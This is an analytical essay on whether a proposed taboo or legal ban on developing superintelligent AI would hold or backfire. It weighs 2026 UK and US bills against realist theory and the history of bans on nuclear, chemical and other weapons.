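# Would a taboo on superintelligence hold, and could it backfire? Realist doubts and unintended effects

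## What a taboo on superintelligence would be, and the doubts about it

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since 2025 a coalition of scientists, campaigners and legislators has argued that nobody should build one, or at least not yet. A prohibition could be a statute or a treaty. It could also become a taboo, so that governments and companies would not consider building superintelligence, just as most governments today would not consider using chemical weapons. Campaigners often cite nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents.

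A norm is a shared standard for how a given kind of actor should behave. For example, states should not harm one another's diplomats, and scientists should not invent data. People do break norms, often after weighing the gain against the disapproval. A taboo is a norm so strong that the people under it do not treat breaking it as an ordinary option. Stigma is social discredit attached to an act, a technology or the people who pursue it. Taboos grow out of stigma, but governments can keep funding a heavily stigmatized technology.

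The best-known modern example is the nuclear taboo. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who popularised the term in a 1999 article, later defined it as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. In her description, the taboo concerns a danger, and people expect awful or uncertain consequences if anyone breaks it. It is also a "bright line" norm, because any use of nuclear weapons, however limited, would immediately put everyone in a different world. Tannenwald adds that the taboo works against national leaders' strong attraction to an "ultimate weapon". A taboo on superintelligence would have to do the same. She says the nuclear case has many, but not all, of the characteristics of a taboo, and some scholars deny that it is one.

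Her explanation of how the taboo arose belongs to constructivism, the view that shared ideas and identities shape what states want as well as what they can do. On this account, a taboo begins with people who lack the power to impose it. In the first decades of the Cold War, the anti-nuclear movement and governments without nuclear weapons set out to stigmatise nuclear use. As the stigma took hold, governments that wanted to be seen as civilised had to justify even hinting at using the bomb. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union developed their own norm of restraint, and each further year without nuclear use made such use seem stranger. By the end of this process, leaders hold back because they think a state like theirs does not do such things, whatever the advantages or drawbacks. In rival explanations, they hold back because they fear retaliation.

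A taboo therefore differs from a law, a treaty or a pause. A law applies within one jurisdiction, where courts enforce it and a legislature can repeal it, and people may obey it without thinking the forbidden act wrong. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they can usually leave. A pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met, and its supporters may look forward to what they want to postpone. Any of these can exist without a taboo, and the taboo Tannenwald describes consists of beliefs and expectations that no statute created. They can also help a taboo form, since a criminal penalty is one of the clearest ways for a society to express condemnation.

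### The campaign for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and once the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

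The Statement's conditions make it less than a call for a taboo, because anyone who accepts them has to keep asking whether they have been met, and a taboo rules out that kind of question. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it simply proposed to require adequate safety measures. The Statement has no legal force, but through 2026 it has served as a reference point for people who want legislation.

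In the United Kingdom, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step toward an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, on his own initiative rather than the government's. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The prohibition would bind the Crown, so state laboratories would not be exempt. The draft also covers "precursors" to superintelligence.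 Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers, developers would have to avoid improving certain AI skills such as cyberattack, and automating AI research would itself be a crime.

The government has refused to support the bill. On the day Sobel presented it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban, and *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026, though Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described further progress as unlikely.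 On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first in the Commons chamber on that subject. If that is right, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on the 13th.

Official opinion in Britain has moved toward control without prohibition. In November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade recommended a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, the Society for Computers & Law reported in *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. On 30 November Burnham told another committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is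 at an AI tipping point* (2026). The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Despite the bright-line language, a company could in principle satisfy all four and still build a superintelligence.

The American bill is stricter on paper. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it combines a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that the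 sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would risk the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* as forced dissolution.

When the bill was unveiled, the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. According to Landes, the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee at that point. Late that month, Common Dreams quoted Sanders urging the new majority to pass a ban. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

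President Trump opposes such controls. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

By Tannenwald's marks of a taboo, the campaign has plenty of language about danger and several proposed prohibitions, but a bright line is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence by performance, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The British definition goes by effect, and covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sanders and Casar use both approaches, and have described the performance test in two ways. Their summary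 covers systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would include a machine that only equals humans. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across most domains. A legislature can settle such differences by vote, but a taboo needs people in many countries to recognise a violation without consulting a definition.

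### Forbidding use and forbidding development

Most of the prohibitions that people compare to a taboo on superintelligence restrict use. The nuclear taboo, for example, allows a state to design, build and deploy warheads as long as it does not fire them first. The campaign against superintelligence asks for more because it aims to prohibit development.

A state that accepts a ban on using a weapon can keep the weapon as insurance against rivals who cheat, but a ban on development takes away that insurance. A breach would also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion is a public event with a date and usually a culprit, whereas a company develops an AI system over months inside its own buildings and may not know how capable the system is until it has tested it. A nuclear power that is attacked can often strike back, but if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage,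 a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, there might be nobody able to punish the breach.

Campaigners draw the line this early because they think a taboo on deployment alone would come too late. In an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti argues that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives rather than tools controlled by humans. If he is right, the danger begins when such a system first runs, perhaps during a test.

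There are precedents for banning the production of a weapon as well as its use. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the Labour peer Lord Hunt, cites two treaties that do both, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Ottawa Treaty on landmines. But armies had used gas and mines for decades before those treaties, and the public knew what the injuries looked like. The nuclear taboo also developed after Hiroshima. A taboo on superintelligence would have to form before anyone had seen the harm it was meant to prevent.

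### The weakness claim and the backfire claim

Sceptics make two separate claims about such a taboo. The first, the weakness claim, is that it will not hold when it matters. Governments and companies may condemn superintelligence while it looks remote or unprofitable. But sceptics argue that once a government or company believes superintelligence is close and a rival is closer to it, the prize will be too large and the fear of losing too strong for moral condemnation to matter. Hunt, who supports a moratorium, concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence. The common objection that China will build it if America does not is a version of the same claim.

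He and Miotti both answer that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. This may well be right, but it is an argument from interest and does not need a taboo. Miotti's programme does not rely on moral feeling alone either. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* he proposes agreements between states, backed by "credible deterrence", with verification that draws on Western control of advanced chips. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe superintelligence can be controlled. If they expect it to escape its makers, restraint is already in their interest and the taboo adds little. If they expect whoever wins the race to command it, the taboo must hold even though they would be more tempted to build it than any earlier weapon.

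The backfire claim is that a taboo could do harm. Stigma might push work into secret programmes, where outsiders cannot inspect it. It might have a chilling effect, in which people abandon permitted work for fear of sanction or controversy. It might also cause adverse selection, in which the norm drives out careful developers and leaves the field to careless ones. Some sceptics add that the stigma could spread to useful kinds of AI, or make building superintelligence more attractive to people who enjoy defying its critics.

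ControlAI's draft shows how a chilling effect could arise. One of the precursor skills it lists is the ability to manipulate people into harmful acts. A researcher who deliberately trained a small model to manipulate, in order to learn how to detect manipulation, might be committing the offence of facilitating superintelligence, and could not argue in defence that the work was an adjunct to other research. In judging recklessness, courts would give extra credit for precautions against creating a superintelligence but not for precautions meant to manage the risks of one, which is the aim of much AI safety research. Even if prosecutors never brought such a case, a university lawyer could advise against the project.

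The two claims pull against each other. A norm with no force chills nobody: if every laboratory ignores the taboo, none has a reason to hide, and no careful developer leaves the field. If the taboo binds everyone, there is no secret programme and no careless rival to inherit the lead, and the remaining harm is the loss of useful research and of whatever good a safe superintelligence might have done. (Defiance is a partial exception, since it needs only that somebody hear the condemnation.)

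Both claims can be true if the taboo binds some actors and not others. It might hold back university researchers, listed companies and governments that answer to a free press, but not a military programme that answers to nobody outside it. The same government might also respect the taboo in calm years, which would set back safety research, and then drop it in a crisis. A sceptic who makes both claims therefore has to explain who would comply and who would not. A defender of the taboo has to show that enough actors would comply, or that those most likely to defy it lack the chips, money or skill to succeed alone.

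### Evidence about a taboo that does not exist

Nobody can observe a taboo on superintelligence, so every argument about it is indirect. Theories of international politics identify the conditions under which restraint should last or fail, but they cannot establish whether those conditions will hold, and rival theories can often explain the same event. Game models are more exact, because a modeller can derive who races and who holds back from the players' payoffs and beliefs. But the modeller chooses the payoffs, which are a large part of what people disagree about in the case of superintelligence.

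Historical cases involve real decisions made under pressure. A single lasting ban on a useful weapon is enough to show that taboos can bind, though a single collapse shows that they don't always. We can't estimate from these cases how likely the next taboo is to hold, because there are few of them and most concern the use of weapons. Survey experiments, in which researchers vary the details of a scenario and compare the answers, can isolate a cause in a way that history seldom can. But they record how respondents judge an imagined crisis, which may be a poor guide to how a cabinet would act in a real one.

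The most direct measurements bearing on the backfire claim come from other restricted sciences, where researchers can count the papers, grants and people that a field lost. Those counts can show that a restriction discouraged permitted work. Applying this result to AI requires assuming that AI developers would respond similarly, although a few very rich companies do most of the leading work and are in a stronger position than a university biologist who depends on public grants. The present conduct of governments and AI companies is evidence about the actors a taboo would have to bind, but prohibition is still only a proposal, so they face no penalty for acting against it.

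## Realist theory: do taboos restrain states or only follow their interests?

The claim that taboos are weak has a long history in the study of international politics. Realists hold that states act mainly for power and security because no higher authority protects them. In their view, a moral rule that seems to restrain a powerful state usually describes what that state wanted to do anyway. If they are right, campaigners can't restrain states by changing what people condemn.

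### The realist argument

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) builds realism on five assumptions: no authority stands above states; every state has some capacity to hurt the others; no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change overnight; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate. None of these assumptions implies conflict by itself, and the wish to survive is defensive. Together, Mearsheimer argues, they lead states to fear one another. A threatened state has nobody to call for help, so it must look after itself in what Kenneth Waltz called a "self-help" system. In Mearsheimer's view, the best protection is to be stronger than any state that might attack.

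Realists disagree about how much power states want. Waltz argues that states seek security and may settle for the existing balance of power, while Mearsheimer argues that they seek as much advantage over others as they can get. If Waltz is right, a state would pursue superintelligence mainly for fear that a rival might get it first, whereas Mearsheimer's theory implies that a state would want it even if no rival were trying to get it.

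Rivals do cooperate in the realist world, but two worries limit what they can agree on. States worry about relative gains, so they will turn down a deal that benefits both sides if the other side benefits more. They also worry about cheating, which is most dangerous in military matters because a new weapon can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheating state to inflict a decisive defeat. Mearsheimer allows that states can overcome both worries when a deal roughly matches the distribution of power and gives each side enough assurance against cheating, and he cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War as examples.

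He also argues that the most powerful states write international rules to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that the rules have no independent effect on what states do. He uses NATO as an example. In his account, the balance between two superpowers kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and the alliance was an American tool for managing that balance.

Mearsheimer writes about negotiated institutions, but his argument extends easily to taboos. If rules reflect interests, states will keep the rules that require little sacrifice and break the ones that require a lot. On this view, a taboo lasts for decades because powerful states have little to gain from breaking it, so its long record of compliance is not evidence that it would restrain a state that badly wanted to break it.

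In a 1995 reply, the political scientist John Ruggie pointed out that American policymakers after 1945 wanted to build international institutions as well as manage the balance of power, and supported the United Nations and European unification, for example. Realists consistently opposed them. That opposition is hard to explain if institutions made no difference, although the episode shows only what the policymakers wanted, not whether the institutions later restrained anyone.

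### Restraint without moral belief

Some writers accept that states are self-interested but still think a norm can change what they do. The economist Thomas Schelling explained limits in war through focal points, solutions that people converge on because they stand out. Two enemies who cannot trust each other and can barely talk may still both stop at a conspicuous line, such as "no nuclear weapons." Neither has to think that crossing it is wrong. "Only small nuclear weapons, and only against troops" is not such a line, because each side would interpret it differently. Tannenwald (1999) reports in *The Nuclear Taboo* that Schelling said the distinction between small nuclear weapons and conventional ones was real because people believed in it, even though American officials thought it was false.

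The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition" rather than a "taboo". He thinks a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have written strategies for using the bomb and have considered using it in many crises. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises his argument that nuclear states deter themselves because the effects of an attack would be so horrendous that the state responsible would lose its reputation. A review reprinted by the bookseller Powell's calls Paul's tradition "a social norm based on calculation of interest".

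On Mearsheimer's account, states would behave the same way if the norm disappeared. Schelling and Paul imply that they would behave differently, because the norm is part of what makes using nuclear weapons harmful to the state that uses them. But such a norm depends on other people. Schelling's line loses much of its value once somebody crosses it, and the reputational damage Paul describes requires an audience that finds out, disapproves and can do something about it.

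### Why non-use is hard to explain

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence explains part of this record well. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was becoming able to strike back at the United States, and neither side could expect to gain from striking first. An article in War on the Rocks argues that throughout the Cold War, leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike because it would bring retaliation.

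Deterrence explains non-use less well in wars against opponents that had no bomb. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear ones, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands. Tannenwald suggests that these attackers may have counted on the stigma against nuclear weapons to protect them. Price and Tannenwald conclude in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of either nuclear or chemical weapons.

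Even without retaliation, however, there are several reasons a leader might hold back.

| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | When restraint should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its allies would strike back | Nobody can retaliate |
| Low military utility | The weapon would not achieve much | A suitable target appears and other weapons cannot destroy it |
| Reputation | Allies and voters would turn against the user | The user can hide the act, or the audience approves of it |
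| Moral aversion | The leader thinks it is wrong | A leader without that belief takes office |

In most crises all four reasons favour restraint, so we cannot tell from restraint alone which one mattered. Social scientists call this problem observational equivalence. The political scientist Reid Pauly faced it when he studied the records of Cold War wargames. He tested deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics as explanations. According to a review from ISSF, a forum for security studies, he acknowledged that any of them might operate alone or in combination.

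To separate the effects of a taboo from those of material interests, Tannenwald studies wars in which the two favored different choices, especially those in which retaliation was a minor worry. She also reads what officials said to each other in private. If material causes were enough, she argues, the minutes should show officials weighing targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a taboo was at work, some officials should treat it as a constraint that other people's beliefs impose on them, and others should say that using the bomb is wrong. Paul's account also predicts the first of these two responses to a taboo, which doesn't require officials to hold the moral belief themselves, whereas the second does.

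### Korea

When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States and its allies faced possible defeat. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but could do little to threaten American territory, and American leaders thought it would not risk a global war. President Truman and his advisers repeatedly discussed using atomic weapons and decided against it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons against using the bomb in Korea. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe, Korea offered few useful targets, and an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. These reasons could be enough for a sceptic, but Tannenwald replies that they were not independent of the emerging norm. Officers tended to find good targets in Korea if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed its use. In March 1951 a research group told the American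 command that there were many large targets, but that the forces were not ready to hit them because almost no troops had trained for atomic warfare. Tannenwald attributes this unreadiness partly to Truman's reluctance, since Hiroshima, to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

President Eisenhower did not share that reluctance, and the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 by 1953. His National Security Council discussed atomic weapons seven times that spring. In March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on the bomb. Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The meetings were secret, so the two men were not saying this to impress Moscow or voters. They saw the norm as an obstacle even though they wanted to be rid of it, which is hard to reconcile with the view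 that norms have no effect of their own.

The end of the Korean War fits the realist view better. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, to take effect the following year if the armistice talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that American restraint was partly luck, but argues that the taboo had gained time by preventing casual use of the bomb. A realist can answer that the government was preparing to break the taboo as soon as the war required it. Since the talks succeeded, nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

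Moral and strategic motives are hard to separate even within one person. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over the command in Korea in 1951, may well have had both for opposing nuclear use. Tannenwald quotes him calling it "the ultimate in immorality", except in retaliation or to save the homeland. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, quotes him predicting that nuclear use could leave America "friendless and isolated in a hostile world".

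### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its nuclear weapons. According to McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, fear of nuclear retaliation by the Soviet Union or China played very little part in that restraint. There were plenty of ports, bridges and airfields to hit, and he thought nuclear strikes on them might have killed fewer people than the war did.

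Tannenwald finds moral objections to using nuclear weapons among the senior officials of those years. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy in Europe relied on the threat to do so. At a conference in 1997, he denied that world opinion had influenced the decision not to use them and said that nuclear use had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald doubts his claim about world opinion. If she is right, officials' later accounts of their own motives deserve some skepticism, even when the motives they describe are moral.

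Her most telling evidence comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation who wanted the United States to use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1965 he described hypothetical designs to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would only propel other munitions, so the target would suffer conventional effects. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed all the designs. Cohen concluded that the taboo was on setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, whatever its effects.

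This is one frustrated enthusiast's recollection, but it comes close to a controlled comparison. The designs removed most of the practical objections and the planners still did not change their minds, so low military utility is a poor explanation for their reaction. Moral aversion would explain it, and so would Schelling's focal-point argument that a simple line is worth defending even against exceptions that look harmless.

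President Nixon's case suggests that concern for reputation can restrain a leader. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons would have caused an uproar at home and abroad and damaged his whole foreign policy. Tannenwald thinks Nixon saw nothing wrong with nuclear use and would probably have gone ahead if he could have kept it secret.

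Sceptics also have a material explanation for American nuclear restraint in Vietnam, which is that American leaders feared that invading the North, or using nuclear weapons there, would bring China into the war. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was lower than the civilians did, so it cannot fully explain why the civilians were so unwilling to consider nuclear weapons. But the risk was serious, so Vietnam is not a clean test of whether the taboo restrained American leaders.

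Schwartz objects to the word "taboo" because policymakers have seriously considered nuclear use many times. He also cites survey experiments in which large shares of the public support nuclear use in some scenarios. He accepts that a weaker norm exists and that fear of foreign reactions was a major restraint on American leaders. His disagreement with Tannenwald is therefore narrower than his title suggests, and his position on the historical cases is close to Paul's.

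### How norms might form interests

Constructivists have a deeper objection to realism. Realists treat interests as given and ask whether a norm ever overrides them. Tannenwald argues that a norm can also change what a state sees as its interests.

Tannenwald's clearest example is the 1991 Gulf War. President Bush decided in advance that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Realists would say that America did not need them because its conventional forces were strong enough. Tannenwald agrees, but she argues that America had such good alternatives partly because earlier governments had spent decades looking for ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had thought the atomic bomb as legitimate as any other explosive. By 1991 most officials did not regard nuclear weapons as an option to weigh against others.

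Other causes could have produced the same shift. The Soviet Union caught up with the American arsenal, which made conventional forces more valuable regardless of anyone's moral views. Tannenwald acknowledges that both accounts predict the move away from nuclear weapons in American defence policy, so this long-term change can't show which account is right either.

Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, take a third position. They think the debate between "rational" and "normative" explanations lumps together causes that can work against each other. Deterrence can work because nuclear war would be catastrophic, or because a threat to start one is believable. Moral restraint can come from a taboo on the weapon, or from the rule against killing civilians. They add that people argue about which norms apply and what they mean, and that whoever builds the larger coalition decides what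 a norm permits. Survey researchers have mostly ignored this mechanism.

Whether new low-yield, accurate nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely depends on what restrains leaders. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones. If leaders are restrained by fear of catastrophic damage or concern for civilians, such weapons make nuclear use more likely. If the taboo is on nuclear weapons as such, they should change little, and if credible threats keep the peace, they may make use less likely. Goddard and Larkin think the result depends on who wins the argument over these weapons. They warn that campaigners who condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate may help the advocates of precise ones, who can reply that the criticism doesn't apply to their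 weapons.

The campaign against superintelligence runs a similar risk, because a developer could accept the safety conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence and claim to have met them.

### Whether either claim can be falsified

A state would refute the strong realist claim if it gave up a large gain, with no fear of retaliation, because its leaders thought the act was wrong. The Johnson administration came close to doing this in Vietnam, but realists can attribute its restraint to fear of China. Realists can also protect the claim by counting a good reputation among people who hold the norm as an interest, but then every act of compliance serves an interest and no evidence could count against the claim.

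Constructivist claims are similarly hard to disprove. Tannenwald says that norms can develop despite seemingly contradictory behaviour, such as the American nuclear build-up. If so, it is hard to say what behaviour would show that a norm was absent. She also argues that her explanation is more powerful because it leaves room for material causes, while her rivals exclude norms. But an explanation that allows for more causes will always fit more of the record, and is not better supported for that reason.

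Both sides could do better by stating their predictions in advance, as Goddard and Larkin have begun to do for precise weapons. On the evidence so far, the strongest form of realism looks wrong, since Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon all saw real drawbacks to breaking the norm, even though they wished it didn't exist. The norm could influence them without their believing in it, which favours Paul's account over a taboo in the full sense. The evidence of moral belief is stronger for McNamara and his colleagues, though it rests partly on what they said afterwards.

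All of this evidence comes from the United States, where voters and allies can punish a leader who breaks a norm. Tannenwald accepts that norms may restrain an open democracy more easily than other states. None of these wars threatened America's survival, and no nuclear state has yet faced destruction and chosen not to use its arsenal.

### What realism predicts for superintelligence

Mearsheimer's assumptions imply that a taboo would have poor prospects if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Relative gains would matter more than in any earlier agreement, because the state that came second might never recover. A state that cheated could win outright before anyone caught it. The restraints in the nuclear cases would also weaken, because the winner would have no retaliation to fear and could ignore the anger of allies it no longer needed.

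A realist would therefore expect the states that are behind to want a ban more than the leading state does. An agreement might still be possible if it reflected the balance of power and made cheating easy to detect. But states would comply mainly because of inspection, and realists would expect the moral language to fade if inspection failed.

Miotti and Lord Hunt reply that an uncontrollable system would threaten its own builder. This argument fits realist assumptions. A government that was sure it would lose control would hold back even if its rivals were racing ahead, and realists would say that any taboo that formed followed from that interest.

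No government can be sure that it could control a superintelligence. A leader who thinks control is likely may accept the risk for the benefits. A leader who thinks control is unlikely may still build one if a rival is about to, because holding back would not remove the danger and would let the rival dominate if it did keep control. Self-interest supports restraint most strongly when governments all think the risk is high and expect each other to act on that belief.

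A norm could help with both conditions. Governments could use it as a focal point to judge where the others intended to stop, though rival definitions of superintelligence would make that point unclear. A norm could also affect how seriously officials take the danger. In 1945 hardly anyone with power over the atomic bomb thought it needed special restraint. Five years later many did, though by then they had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

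## The record of weapons bans: can a technology that promises decisive advantage be stigmatized?

Price and Tannenwald describe the realist argument about weapons bans as the "dictum that only useless weapons are banned". A more careful version holds that bans last on weapons whose value is small or replaceable and collapse on weapons that win wars. On that version, a taboo on superintelligence would be hard to sustain, because many of the people who want to build it expect it to be more useful than any weapon so far.

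Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, give this view qualified support. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political or military stability. They think military value matters most, and that most successful bans concern weapons that were not very effective. But they argue that far more states would use chemical weapons if only military value mattered. In their account, a ban's feasibility also matters, and depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it and check on one another, and how many of them must agree.

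Several weapons bans have lasted, so the claim that arms control is futile is too sweeping. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that some critics make this claim because they think arms control cannot change conflicting interests.

### Seven weapons compared

The histories in this table come mainly from Scharre and Lamberth, and the outcomes run to 2022. The ratings of usefulness are rough.

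| Weapon and date of ban | Military usefulness | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow (1139) | High: a barely trained commoner could kill an armoured knight | Ordinary bows, which took longer to master | Failed within decades |
| Projectiles dropped from balloons (1899) | Unknown at the time | Artillery, within its range | Failed in 1914 |
| Expanding bullets (1899) | Moderate: they stop a person more reliably | Ordinary bullets | Mostly held |
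| Poison gas (1899 and 1925) | Disputed | High explosive | Failed in 1915; mostly held after 1925, with serious breaches |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Some | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Clear, especially for defending a border | Anti-vehicle mines, in part | Most states joined; the United States, Russia and China did not |
| Nuclear weapons (no ban on possession that the nuclear powers accept) | Very high | None with the same deterrent effect | No use in war since 1945; large arsenals remain |

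The crossbow fits the hypothesis best. A church council forbade Christians to use it against one another, and Scharre and Lamberth think this was probably because it threatened the social order. Rulers who disliked the weapon still hurried to hire crossbowmen. Expanding bullets and blinding lasers support the hypothesis as opposite cases, because armies could give them up and achieve much the same effect by other means.

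The balloon ban fits less well. Delegates at the Hague peace conference of 1899 agreed to it for five years, and a second conference renewed it in 1907. A month into the First World War, Germany bombed Liège from an airship, missed the target and killed nine civilians. German air raids on Britain during the war killed about 1,400 people but achieved little militarily. The ban collapsed because governments hoped that bombing from the air would work. The first ban on gas collapsed for a similar reason. By the spring of 1915 Germany wanted a way out of the trench stalemate and feared that France would use gas first. These failures suggest that a ban is in danger as soon as a government believes a weapon may be decisive, even if the belief is wrong.

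A weapon's value also depends on the threats its owner faces. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many states signed the mine treaty in the calm after the Cold War because they were not using mines anyway. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine and Finland suggested that they might withdraw.

Japan's abandonment of guns is the extreme case. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried firearms in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in 1603, they put gunsmiths on salary, whether or not they made guns, and ordered only a few hundred weapons a year. The restrictions lasted about 250 years, during which Japan had no strong foreign enemy and almost no internal revolt. They ended after an American squadron with far heavier cannon arrived in 1853. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the wealthy in 1523 but lifted the restriction twenty years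 later, when he went to war with France. A government can therefore give up even a very effective weapon if it has no rival to fear, but the United States and China each have such a rival in AI.

### Usefulness judged after the ban

The table's usefulness column partly reflects whether each ban held, which is the outcome it is supposed to explain. If a ban holds, nobody learns how to use the weapon well, and later observers conclude that it was of little use. No army has fielded lasers built to blind, for example, so nobody knows how useful they would be in battle. If a ban fails, armies improve the weapon until it looks indispensable.

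Stigma can reduce investment in a weapon, which makes it harder to tell whether states avoided the weapon because it was stigmatized or because it was useless. Historians often say that the great powers did not fight with gas in the Second World War partly because their armies were unprepared. Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of preparation needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. A scholar who cites poor preparation as evidence that gas was useless may be mistaking an effect of the stigma for its cause.

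This argument comes from Richard Price's work on the chemical weapons taboo. Price uses a method called genealogy, which he takes from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how people came to see a practice as abnormal, without assuming that the practice's own features made this inevitable. In Price's account the taboo on gas owes a lot to accident:

1. The 1899 conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. Delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant.
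2. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the champions of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas, especially in Britain and the United States. They wanted protective tariffs and money for chemical warfare departments. Opponents of gas spread the same fears, and the campaign ended up strengthening demands for a ban.
3. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on using gas first. His expert subcommittee had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Delegates accepted the ban because it seemed only to repeat earlier ones and left them free to prepare for gas warfare.
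4. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

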